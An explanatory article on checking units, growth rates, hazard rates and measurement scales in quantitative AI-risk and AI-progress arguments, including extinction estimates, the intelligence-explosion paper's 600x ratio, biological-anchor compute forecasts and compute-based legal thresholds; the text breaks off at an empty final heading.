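# Checking the units in quantitative arguments about AI risk

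## Units, rates and probabilities needed to check an AI risk estimate

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on numbers, such as how fast the computing behind AI systems grows, how long a task a system can finish, or how probable a catastrophe is. Checking the units means asking what each number counts, what period it covers, and whether two numbers being compared count the same thing. In September 2026, for example, news outlets reported a claim by a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, gives no time period. A 10% chance over the next ten years is a very different risk from a 10% chance over the rest of the century, so nobody can judge the claim without knowing which period the researcher meant.

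Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, included a period in his estimate. He wrote on X that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Shendruk (2026), *Stop trusting the extinction math*. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the period, as "in the next 10 years". Other versions changed it or made it ambiguous. A few lines below the quotation, Shendruk restated the claim as a chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030", which was then three or four years away. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, wrote "within the decade", which could mean ten years or the end of the 2020s. Whether 10% is a sensible figure is a separate question about evidence. Shendruk calls it "a hunch with a percent sign", but both sides of the dispute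 over such figures, known as P(doom), need to know what period the figure covers.

### Dimension, unit and "per what"

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as time, money or a count of arithmetic operations. A unit is a standard amount of it, such as an hour or a dollar. Changing the unit changes the number but not the quantity, so 90 minutes and 1.5 hours are the same length of time. Quantities of different dimensions can't be compared in size, so it makes no sense to ask whether three hours is more than five dollars.

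Totals and rates are easy to confuse because they often have similar names. FLOP is a total number of arithmetic operations, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A petaflop/s-day is a total, though its name looks like a rate. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* explains it as 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second kept up for one day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Comparing a chip's speed with the size of a training run requires a running time.

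When a writer divides one quantity by another of the same dimension, the units cancel and leave a pure number, but the reader still needs to know which quantity was divided by which. Stanford GSB (2026) reported a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the impact of artificial general intelligence could be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and come "10 times faster". That wording doesn't give either period in years. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* gives a fuller version from a podcast, in which Hassabis spoke of a decade instead of a century, so readers can check the speed against events. Together, the two tens imply a hundred times the impact per year, since ten times as much would happen in a tenth of the time. Readers still can't check the size of the impact, because Hassabis named no unit for it,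 and output, income and lives changed would give different answers.

### Converting between growth rates

Writers state growth in four main ways, and each converts into the others. The growth factor *G* is the number that multiplies a quantity over a stated period *T*, such as 4 times per year. Percentage growth is (*G* − 1) × 100, so a growth factor of 4 is growth of 300%, and anyone who turns "4 times" into "400% growth" has counted the starting amount twice. The continuous growth rate *r* is the natural logarithm of the growth factor per unit of time:

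*r* = ln(*G*) / *T*

The doubling time *d* is the time a quantity takes to double. Since the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693,

*d* = 0.693 / *r*  and  *G* = 2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup>

with *T* and *d* in the same unit. For a doubling time of 6 months and a period of 12 months, the exponent is 2 and the growth factor is 4.

| Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Percentage growth per year | Continuous growth rate per year |
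|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5 | 1,050% | 2.45 |
| 5.2 months | 5 | 400% | 1.61 |
| 6 months | 4 | 300% | 1.39 |
| 1.7 years | 1.49 | 49% | 0.40 |
| 2 years | 1.41 | 41% | 0.35 |

Several of these rows are real trends. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, lets readers switch units. According to the dashboard, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020. That is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months, or rising by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, or doubled every 1.7 years.

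The continuous growth rate is the least familiar of the four and the most useful for checking, because you can convert it from one time period to another by multiplying. A quantity that grows fivefold in a year grows about 14% a month. Adding up twelve months at 14% gives roughly 170%, far short of the true 400%, because each month's growth builds on the last. The continuous rate is 0.134 per month, and multiplying by twelve gives the annual rate of 1.61.

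The 3.4-month row comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which reported that the largest training runs had grown by more than 300,000 times since 2012, whereas Moore's Law, with a two-year doubling time, would have given only 7 times. By the formulas, a factor of 300,000 is 18.2 doublings, which take 62 months at 3.4 months each. Over 62 months, a quantity that doubles every two years grows about 6 times, close to OpenAI's 7. But AI Impacts quotes the same passage with an 18-month doubling time for Moore's Law and a comparison figure of 12. Both figures are far below 300,000, but anyone relying on the 7 itself would have to specify which doubling time they were using.

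### Hazard rates and cumulative probability

The hazard rate *h* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Its unit is "per year", "per month" or similar. The cumulative probability *P* is the chance that the event happens at least once before a deadline. It has no unit, but it can't be interpreted without the deadline.

For a constant hazard the two are linked by a short derivation. Cut the time *t* up to the deadline into *n* equal steps. The chance of getting through one step without the event is about 1 − *ht*/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. As the steps get shorter the product approaches exp(−*ht*), so

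*P* = 1 − exp(−*ht*)  and, going the other way,  *h* = −ln(1 − *P*) / *t*

A constant hazard of 1% per year gives a 63% chance over a century, whereas adding the yearly figures would give 100%. For small probabilities and short periods, dividing the total probability by the number of years approximates the annual hazard well enough. When the probability is large, division gives too low a figure. For example, an 80% chance over ten years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 16% per year, but division gives 8%.

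Applying the formula to the September 2026 claim, with 10% as its lower bound, shows how much the reporting changed the claim. Over the ten years Hubinger gave, 10% is a hazard of 1.05% per year. Over the three to four years until 2030, depending on whether 2030 itself counts, it is a hazard of between 2.5% and 3.2% per year. A hazard that high would give a probability of between 22% and 27% over the full decade. If a reader took the bare headline to mean "this century", the hazard would be 0.14% per year, about a seventh of the ten-year figure.

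Assuming a constant hazard makes it easier to compare two forecasts, and doesn't require believing that the hazard really is constant. Someone who expects the danger to cluster around the arrival of a particular kind of system will put most of the 10% into a few years. For a varying hazard, the formula uses the sum of the hazards over the period in place of *ht* and is otherwise unchanged. Anyone whose conclusion depends on the hazard being constant needs to justify that assumption.

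### Scales on which "twice" has a meaning

Calling one value "twice" another is meaningful only on some scales. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose. On a ratio scale, such as length, one can only multiply every value by a constant, as in converting inches to feet. Zero means none of the thing, and "twice as long" holds in every unit. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, one can also add a constant, because the zero is set by convention. Temperatures of 20 °C and 10 °C convert to 68 °F and 50 °F, so the first number is no longer twice the second. Stevens noted that calendar dates are also on an interval scale, while periods of time are on a ratio scale. One can therefore halve or double the number of years left until a 2030 deadline, but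 not the date itself.

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) states the rule behind this, which is that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so one should use only what stays the same between them. Statisticians have disputed how widely the rule applies. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to its use as a guide to data analysis, above all in statistical software. Their objection does not apply to the narrower use of checking whether a claim still holds when an arbitrary zero is moved. If it does not hold, the claim depends on where the zero was placed.

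Hours and FLOP are ratio scales, but most scores that rank AI models against each other are not. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn the difference between two players' ratings into expected results, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models into one score, is similar in this respect. Epoch AI explains that the scale is arbitrary and that it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 as reference points. GPT-5 therefore scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but if Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, it would score 67% higher without any change in either model.

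The ratio of two slopes stays the same when the scores are shifted or rescaled. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024. For models of the older kind, it rose by 6 points a year. Subtracting 130 from every score and dividing by 20 changes the slopes to 0.7 and 0.3 per year, but their ratio is still 2.3. It is therefore meaningful to say that progress on the index is 2.3 times as fast, but not that models are 2.3 times as capable. How far the ratio applies outside the index depends on whether equal steps in score are equal steps in the ability that matters, and Epoch warns that other things people care about need not be linear in its points.

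The central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is also of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the earlier pace, the denominator of this ratio, is that of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. That spread comes from the choice of tests and models, not the choice of unit, and reflects real uncertainty about how much progress has sped up.

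News reports often miss this distinction. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) attributes to METR the finding that AI gets "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling is in METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. A time horizon is a number of hours, so it can be "twice as long", but "twice as good" requires a scale of goodness with a true zero, which no one has.

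The two sorts of scale can be related, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the time horizon, so every doubling adds the same amount and progress follows a roughly straight line. When the ECI began, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. If that held throughout, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months and 6 points a year a doubling every 10 months, and the ratio between the two rates would again be 2.3.

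### Three faults and a procedure for finding them

The simplest error is a missing unit, as in a risk of "more than 10%" with no time period. It is usually easy to fix, because the original source often gave the period and someone quoting it left it out. Without the period, the number doesn't support any conclusion about urgency.

A comparison of quantities in different units is harder to spot, because each number may be complete on its own. Shendruk also reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which the highest group median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 4.75%, from general experts on existential risk. Hubinger's 10% is about twice that, but it covers ten years rather than 78. Assuming a constant hazard, Hubinger's figure is equivalent to 1.05% per year and the survey's to 0.06%, a difference of a factor of about 17. Without that assumption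 the gap could be smaller, but it cannot be less than a factor of two, because a forecaster who gives 4.75% for the whole period up to 2100 cannot give more than that for any ten years within it.

The remaining fault is a comparison whose result depends on the unit of time. Training compute grows by a factor of 5 per year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Dividing the first factor by the second suggests that compute grows 3.4 times as fast. The same division gives 1.1 with the monthly factors, 1.14 and 1.03, and 11 with the two-year factors. The underlying growth is the same in each case, so none of these results can be how many times as fast compute grows. The ratio of the continuous growth rates is 4.0 for any period.

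A check for all of these faults takes five steps:

1. Name the quantity on each side, and say whether it is a total, a rate, a score or a probability.
2. Supply the period or the deadline, from the original statement where there is one.
3. Convert both sides to the same unit.
4. Change that unit, from years to months for example, and see whether the conclusion moves.
5. Ask what the argument needed. A conclusion that only requires one number to be larger than another can survive a bad estimate of how much larger.

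Suppose someone argues that the cost of training frontier models must be climbing steeply because training compute grows 5 times a year while chip performance per dollar improves by only 49% a year. Both growth factors, 5 for total operations in a training run and 1.49 for performance per dollar, are per year, so dividing the first by the second gives the yearly growth factor of the cost, about 3.4. Converting both to monthly factors before dividing gives 1.106, which compounds to the same 3.4 over twelve months. The argument holds, and the result is close to Epoch's own figure for the growth of training costs, 3.5 times a year.

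## Comparing growth rates without depending on the choice of year or month

A well-known argument about AI and technological progress includes a ratio that changes with the unit of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their summary says that the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing "more than 500x faster" than that of humans, and a later table gives the figure as 600 or more. Other writers have repeated the comparison. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, for example, says the growth has been "hundreds of times faster".

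The figure of 600 falls to 82 under a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of year or month. The prediction of a century of progress in a decade still holds after this correction, but a claim about how far AI progress could slow down does not.

### Where the factor of 25 comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to contribute as much. To estimate its growth, they ask how many times more copies of a model companies could run each year if its ability stayed the same. Running a model of a given ability gets about 10 times cheaper each year, which is a gain in what they call inference efficiency. They estimate from chip sales and company revenue that the computing power available for running models, or inference compute, grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Together, these would let companies run about 25 times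 (10 × 2.5) as many copies each year.

The factor of 10 comes mainly from prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in late 2022. By early 2025, a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop. Prices fell by a factor of 8 per year if that drop took three years, and by a factor of about 15 per year if it took the two and a quarter years from November 2022 to March 2025, so 10 is a reasonable round figure.

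The theoretical support for a tenfold yearly fall in running costs is weaker. Effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year, and the paper claims that doubling it roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. A footnote cites a study of a board game that fits this, but also works through language models, where halving the running cost takes four times the effective compute. At that rate, a tenfold rise in effective compute makes models only 3.2 times cheaper to run, and AI research effort grows about 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold. Past prices fit the higher figure better, though they also reflect competition between sellers.

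In other respects, a factor of 25 a year is a cautious estimate. It leaves out a further factor of 3 a year that Anthropic informally attributed to improvements made after a model's main training, which would raise the total to 75. It is also based on the assumption that companies use every gain to run more copies, when they could run fewer, smarter ones.

### One pair of growth rates, many ratios

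MacAskill and Moorhouse use growth of at most 4% a year for human researchers. In a footnote, they state that 25x growth is 600 times faster than 4% growth, but they don't show the division. Dividing the percentages, 2,400% by 4%, gives exactly 600, while dividing 25 by 0.04 gives 625. Another row of their tables confirms that they divided the percentages. For AI effort growing 5 times a year, they give a ratio of 100, which is 400% divided by 4%. Dividing 5 by 0.04 would give 125. In the summary, they give a ratio of 500 and use a looser figure for human research effort, growth of "less than 5%" a year.

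So the 600 is a ratio of yearly percentages, and it changes when the same growth is stated over another period:

| Period | Growth of AI effort | Growth of human effort | Ratio of percentages | Ratio of continuous rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.89% | 0.011% | 82 | 82 |
| Month | 31% | 0.33% | 94 | 82 |
| Year | 2,400% | 4% | 600 | 82 |
| Decade | 9.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>% | 48% | 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 82 |

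The faster-growing quantity gains more from compounding as the period gets longer, so the ratio of percentages rises without limit. Over very short periods there is hardly any compounding, and the ratio approaches 82. Dividing the continuous growth rates, 3.22 and 0.039 per year, gives 82 directly. AI effort doubles every 79 days and human effort every 17.7 years, so AI effort doubles 82 times in the time human effort takes to double once.

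The correction also brings the paper's scenarios closer together. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios, the growth of AI effort depends on whether computing power keeps expanding and whether AI starts to speed up its own software development (a software feedback loop).

| Scenario | Growth factor per year | Ratio in the paper | Ratio of continuous rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates | 25 | 600 | 82 |
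| Next decade, no feedback loop | 12 | 300 | 63 |
| Next decade, with feedback loop | 50 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Decade after AI matches human researchers, conservative | 5 | 100 | 41 |

The fastest scenario's figure is ten times the slowest's in the paper's column, but less than two and a half times the slowest's in the last column. A reader who sees 100 and 1,000 will think the choice of scenario matters more than it does.

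The argument requires AI effort to grow much faster than human effort, and 82 times as fast is enough. A commenter on the post announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explained that the claim would hold even if AI never became smarter than people, because the quantity of AI research effort would still grow much faster than that of human effort. That explanation does not depend on the figure of 600.

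### What a hundredfold slowdown would mean

MacAskill and Moorhouse draw one conclusion that depends on the size of the ratio. They write that "even if current rates of AI progress slow by a factor of 100x", the combined research labour of humans and AI will still grow far more rapidly than before. If the ratio is 600, a hundredfold slowdown seems to leave AI growing six times as fast as human effort, but if the ratio is 82, it leaves AI growing more slowly than human effort.

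The right result depends on what slows down. The claim holds if the yearly percentage is divided by 100, which turns 2,400% into 24%. When AI and human effort are equal in size, the total grows by 14% a year, the average of 24% and 4%, and this rate rises towards 24% as AI's share grows.

But "slow" more naturally means that the same gain takes longer. If AI progress slows by a factor of 100, a 25-fold gain that used to take one year takes a century, and the doubling time rises from 79 days to 21.5 years. AI effort would then grow by 3.3% a year, less than the 4% for human researchers. When AI and human effort are equal in size, total effort would grow by about 3.6% a year, slightly slower than human effort alone, so the claim fails. AI effort that started smaller than human effort would also never catch up with it.

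Even in the 24% version, the claim leaves out that a slowdown would also delay the point at which AI matches human researchers. Suppose AI effort starts at a hundredth of human effort. If it grows 25-fold a year, it catches up in about a year and a half, but if it grows 24% a year, it takes 26 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably catch up within two decades.

A smaller slowdown would have been safe to claim. If doubling times became ten times longer, AI effort would still grow 38% a year. The web edition, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), ends with a milder claim of this kind, that at half the current rate AI effort could still overtake human effort and then grow another millionfold within a decade. The millionfold figure holds whether halving the rate means doubling the doubling time or halving the annual percentage growth. In the first case AI effort would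 multiply by 5 each year, or almost ten million-fold over ten years, and in the second it would grow more.

### How much growth a century in a decade requires

The main conclusion doesn't use the ratio between AI and human growth at all. It compares the growth of research effort with the amount needed to speed up technology tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse get that amount from an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

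*g* = *αS*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>−*β*</sup>

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *A* is its level, *S* is research effort and *α* is a constant. The model uses *λ* = 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. It uses *β* = 2.4, so progress gets harder as technology advances and researchers use up the easier ideas. When technology grows at a constant rate, that rate is *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of research effort. If research effort grows 4% a year, technology grows 1.25% a year.

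To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or 21.5. It then has to keep growing ten times as fast as usual, because researchers are using up the easy ideas ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this to mean 40% a year, which multiplies effort by 29 over ten years. Together, the jump and the growth multiply effort by about 620, which they round to 600.

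The model requires a 600-fold increase over a decade, which is 9.2 doublings, or 0.92 a year. Growth of 25-fold a year is 4.6 doublings a year, five times the requirement. In the conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and there is no feedback loop, AI effort grows fivefold a year. That is 2.3 doublings a year, or 2.5 times the requirement.

The step from 4% to 40% has a smaller version of the same fault as the 600. A century of growth at 4% a year multiplies research effort by 50, but ten years at 40% multiplies it by only 29, so 40% is not quite ten times as fast. Using 50, the required increase is nearly 1,100-fold, or just over one doubling a year. This is close to the paper's own numerical result of around 100% growth a year. If effort grows smoothly from the start, without the initial jump, solving the equation exactly gives a slightly higher requirement of about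 1.14 doublings a year. The margins are then about 4 on current trends and 2 in the conservative scenario, so the conclusion still stands.

These margins measure how much the trends can slow before the argument fails, not whether they will slow. The web edition of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds a warning that scaling might well start to produce markedly less impressive results, and that the returns to making the main training run larger may already be diminishing faster than before.

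### Allowing for laboratories and experiments

The equation counts only thinking as an input to research, but researchers also need equipment, materials and time to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to slow progress, but not enough to prevent a century's worth of progress in a decade. They argue that average progress could be very fast even if a few fields stood still, because mathematics, computer science and simulation-based fields could advance a great deal. With so much thinking available, researchers could also plan each experiment far more carefully and get more out of existing data.

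To allow for the obstacles, the paper raises the required increase in research effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. A footnote supports this with a version of the model in which cognitive effort contributes 70% of research effort and physical inputs contribute 30%, a split based on the share of research spending that goes to labour. If physical inputs don't grow at all, cognitive effort has to grow about 43% faster to compensate. That raises the required rate from 0.92 doublings a year to 1.32, or about 9,300-fold over the decade, so 10,000 is a fair allowance within this model.

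A 10,000-fold increase over a decade takes 1.33 doublings a year, which lowers the margin from 5 to 3.5 on current trends and from 2.5 to 1.75 in the conservative scenario. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the conservative scenario as having "orders of magnitude more growth" than a century of progress in a decade needs. Their table gives a ten million-fold increase, which is a thousand times the required 10,000-fold (the text has ten billion, apparently by mistake). But that surplus also depends on the period. After one year, effort has grown 5-fold against a required 2.5-fold, so the surplus is only a factor of two, and it takes ten years to compound to a factor of a thousand.

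Another footnote gives a harsher model, in which some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. As more AI researchers are added, each extra one has less useful work to do during the wait. The growth rate of technology therefore rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Multiplying effort by ten million raises the growth rate from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, which is 13 times the usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that here "the case no longer seems clear", especially since this model leaves out the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

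The concession should be larger, because technology's growth rate reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If research effort grows steadily to ten million times its starting level, technology grows on average about seven times as fast as usual, which gives 70 years of progress in ten. If effort grows 25 times a year, the decade gives about 130 years of progress. Under this model, the conservative scenario falls short of a century and current trends still reach one, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The likelihood of a century of progress in a decade therefore depends much more on how far researchers can run experiments in parallel than on whether AI effort grows 82 or 600 times as fast as human effort.

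### Whether human researchers need the same adjustment

James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, objected that the AI figure includes yearly improvements in algorithms and computing power, while the human figure leaves out the faster computers and better tools that human researchers also get. If computing power is valuable to AI researchers because it lets them analyse data and run simulations, it should be valuable to human researchers for the same reason.

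This criticism is fair. If better tools raised the output of each human researcher by 10% a year, human research effort would grow by 14.4% a year instead of 4%, and the ratio of continuous rates would fall from 82 to 24. The comparison would be far less striking, although AI effort would still be growing much faster.

The effect on the century in a decade is less obvious. More productive human researchers add to total research effort, which supports the conclusion. But if tools have been raising productivity for the past century, that century's progress took more effort than the model assumes, and another century of progress would take more effort too. When the model is recalculated with higher past growth, the conservative scenario no longer produces a century of progress in a decade if adjusted human effort has grown by more than about 13% a year. For the current-trends scenario, the threshold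 is about 34%. Growth in the number of researchers accounts for 4%, so tools would have to have raised each researcher's output by about 9% a year to reach the first threshold and by nearly 29% a year to reach the second. Growth of 9% a year would make a researcher more than 5,000 times as productive after a century. Computers have improved by more than that, but a researcher's whole output has not obviously done so.

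In replying to Fodor, Moorhouse did not address the productivity adjustment. Moorhouse accepted that the trends in computing and algorithms might not continue and that success on benchmarks may not carry over to real research. The reply also made the main claim conditional: continued AI progress could greatly speed up technological development if AI's contribution to research ever matches that of humans. Moorhouse called this plausible but was not very confident of it, whereas the paper rates a century of technological progress in a decade as "more likely than not".

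One of Moorhouse's examples in the reply is relevant to Fodor's objection. If a tool makes a fifth of a researcher's work 1,000 times faster, the researcher gets at most 25% more done, because the other four-fifths takes as long as before. This limits how much human researchers have gained from faster computers. It also limits what AI can add to research while people still have to do some of the work, so the argument applies only once AI can replace human researchers almost completely.

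### Annualising growth from a few months

Continuous growth rates remove the dependence on the unit of time, but they can't make up for a short record. Analysts often annualise growth, which means calculating what a few months' growth would come to if it continued for a full year. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and an annualised 8 times in the first months of 2026.

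An annualised growth factor of 8 can come from a single quarter in which revenue grew only 1.68 times, since 1.68⁴ is about 8. At the 2025 pace of 4.7 times a year, revenue would have grown 1.47 times in that quarter, so the faster rate leaves revenue only 14% higher at the end of it. Annualising also magnifies errors. If the revenue estimate for the end of the quarter were 10% too high, the true annualised factor would be about 5.5, not far above the 2025 figure.

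Even if both figures are accurate, the change from 4.7 to 8 is also smaller than it looks. The continuous growth rates are 1.55 and 2.08 per year, so revenue was growing 1.34 times as fast as in 2025, not 1.7 times. Part of this increase may come from the changing mix of companies. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's at 10 times. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth moves towards 10 times a year even if neither company speeds up.

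Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times. The company's longer-term growth was 10 times a year, so its continuous growth rate slightly less than doubled, although comparing 81 with 10 makes the acceleration look eightfold. To grow 81-fold over the year, Anthropic would have to triple its revenue in each of the next three quarters. Todd thinks that pace is unlikely to last, because there isn't enough computing power available to serve so many more customers.

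## Compute figures as totals, speeds and yearly growth

Many forecasts of AI progress start from computing power, because analysts can measure it more easily than ideas or data. But even careful writers mix up totals in FLOP with speeds in FLOP/s. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis behind the 3.4-month doubling time, uses "PF" for both in a single calculation. The image classifier AlexNet trained on two chips, each with a speed of 0.00158 PF, and the run took a total of 500 PF. The first PF means 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and the second means 10<sup>15</sup> operations. The result is correct because OpenAI multiplied the speed by five and a half days and assumed that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. But a reader who took both figures to be in the same unit would think the run needed about 160,000 pairs of chips.

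### From the speed of a brain to a training total

Estimates of the brain's computing power are speeds. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software. Training an AI model requires a total amount of computation, so a forecaster has to multiply the speed by a length of time.

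Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, did this in several ways to estimate the FLOP needed to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would match that of the Industrial Revolution. The simplest way is the lifetime anchor. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity, so the brain's total is

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> s = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

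Developers have since far exceeded that total. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 20 lifetimes. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. GPT-4 did not set off an industrial revolution, so the unadjusted anchor was too low. Cotra expected this and raised the median about a thousandfold, partly because GPT-3 had already trained on 100 lifetimes' worth of reading.

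Multiplying a speed by seconds gives a total in FLOP, but the forecaster still has to choose which seconds to count. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the combined speed of all nervous systems, about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, by the 10<sup>16</sup> seconds since the first neurons, which gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. This is 10<sup>17</sup> times the lifetime anchor, although both are totals for "training" a human brain.

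Cotra gave the most weight to anchors that start from the brain's speed and then work out how much data a model of that size would need:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per horizon) × (number of horizons)

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second, which is three or four words when reading. The effective horizon length is the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is very short for guessing the next word, but could be very long for skills that pay off only after years. The effective horizon length differs from METR's time horizon.

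Cotra's central values are 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second and about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. With a horizon of 30 subjective seconds and about one horizon of data per parameter, the total is roughly 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, which matches the centre of the short-horizon estimates in a summary by Epoch AI. The medium estimates, with horizons of up to 12 days, centre on 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, and the long ones, with horizons of up to 32 years, on 10<sup>37</sup>. All of them use the same brain speed, so the longer horizon alone raises the total by a factor of 100,000 from the short estimates to the long ones.

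### Why a compute trend alone cannot date AGI

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and expected strong AI at around the same time. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) grants that the hardware forecast was about right, but the forecast for strong AI was wrong. He explains that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how fast people learn to build AI, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. A graph of computing power shows only the first of these.

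Moravec also compared a computer's speed with a brain's, which left out the computation needed for training. A computer as fast as a brain might run a program as capable as a brain, but as Carlsmith points out, training that program requires running it many times.

Cotra's model has an entry for each of Yudkowsky's three factors, which answers part of the objection. But one bad entry was enough to spoil the date. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, describes a check by John Crox of the growth rates that Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, had used. They expected effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, to grow 3.6 times a year. Estimates from Epoch AI put it at 10.7 times. Most of the gap came from algorithms, where they had assumed gains of about 30% a year and the later figure was 200%. (Alexander describes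 this as AI getting "10.7x better" every year, but the number measures an input to training, not how good the resulting model is.)

GPT-3 took 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon estimate is 10<sup>11</sup> times larger. Training compute reaches that estimate in 20 years if it grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, and in 11 years if it grows by a factor of 10.7. The faster rate moves the date from 2040 to 2031 with no change to the brain estimate. Cotra's own median was about 2050, partly because Cotra expected growth in spending to slow.

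Yudkowsky's objection therefore remains valid against anyone who predicts a date from a compute trend alone, but it doesn't make such trends useless. Alexander notes that Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices held up well, and that by early 2026 no new approach had replaced the scaling of existing methods.

Another critic had already objected, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, that Cotra entered the growth rates as single numbers, so the range of possible dates didn't reflect any uncertainty about them. Cotra assumed that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, while the critic preferred 3.5 years, based on the previous decade. Over 25 years, the first rate makes computing 1,000 times cheaper and the second 140 times. The critic thought Cotra was too optimistic, but the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, which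 is faster than either rate.

### Legal thresholds in FLOP and in FLOP/s

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one compute threshold as a total and another as a speed. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Owners had to report any single-site computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

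A cluster exactly at the speed threshold would need a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to reach the total threshold. At a third of its top speed, it would need about five weeks. A cluster a tenth of that size could train a reportable model in under a year without being reportable itself. A much larger cluster used only to answer users' questions would still be reportable. The total threshold therefore applies to a finished model, while the speed threshold applies to a cluster's capacity, even before anyone has trained a model on it.

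Both thresholds cover more as computing grows. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per chip, the data centre could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 19 hours at top speed. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, so a law that sets a fixed total to cover only the few largest models will soon cover many others.

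### Clock ticks and nerve impulses

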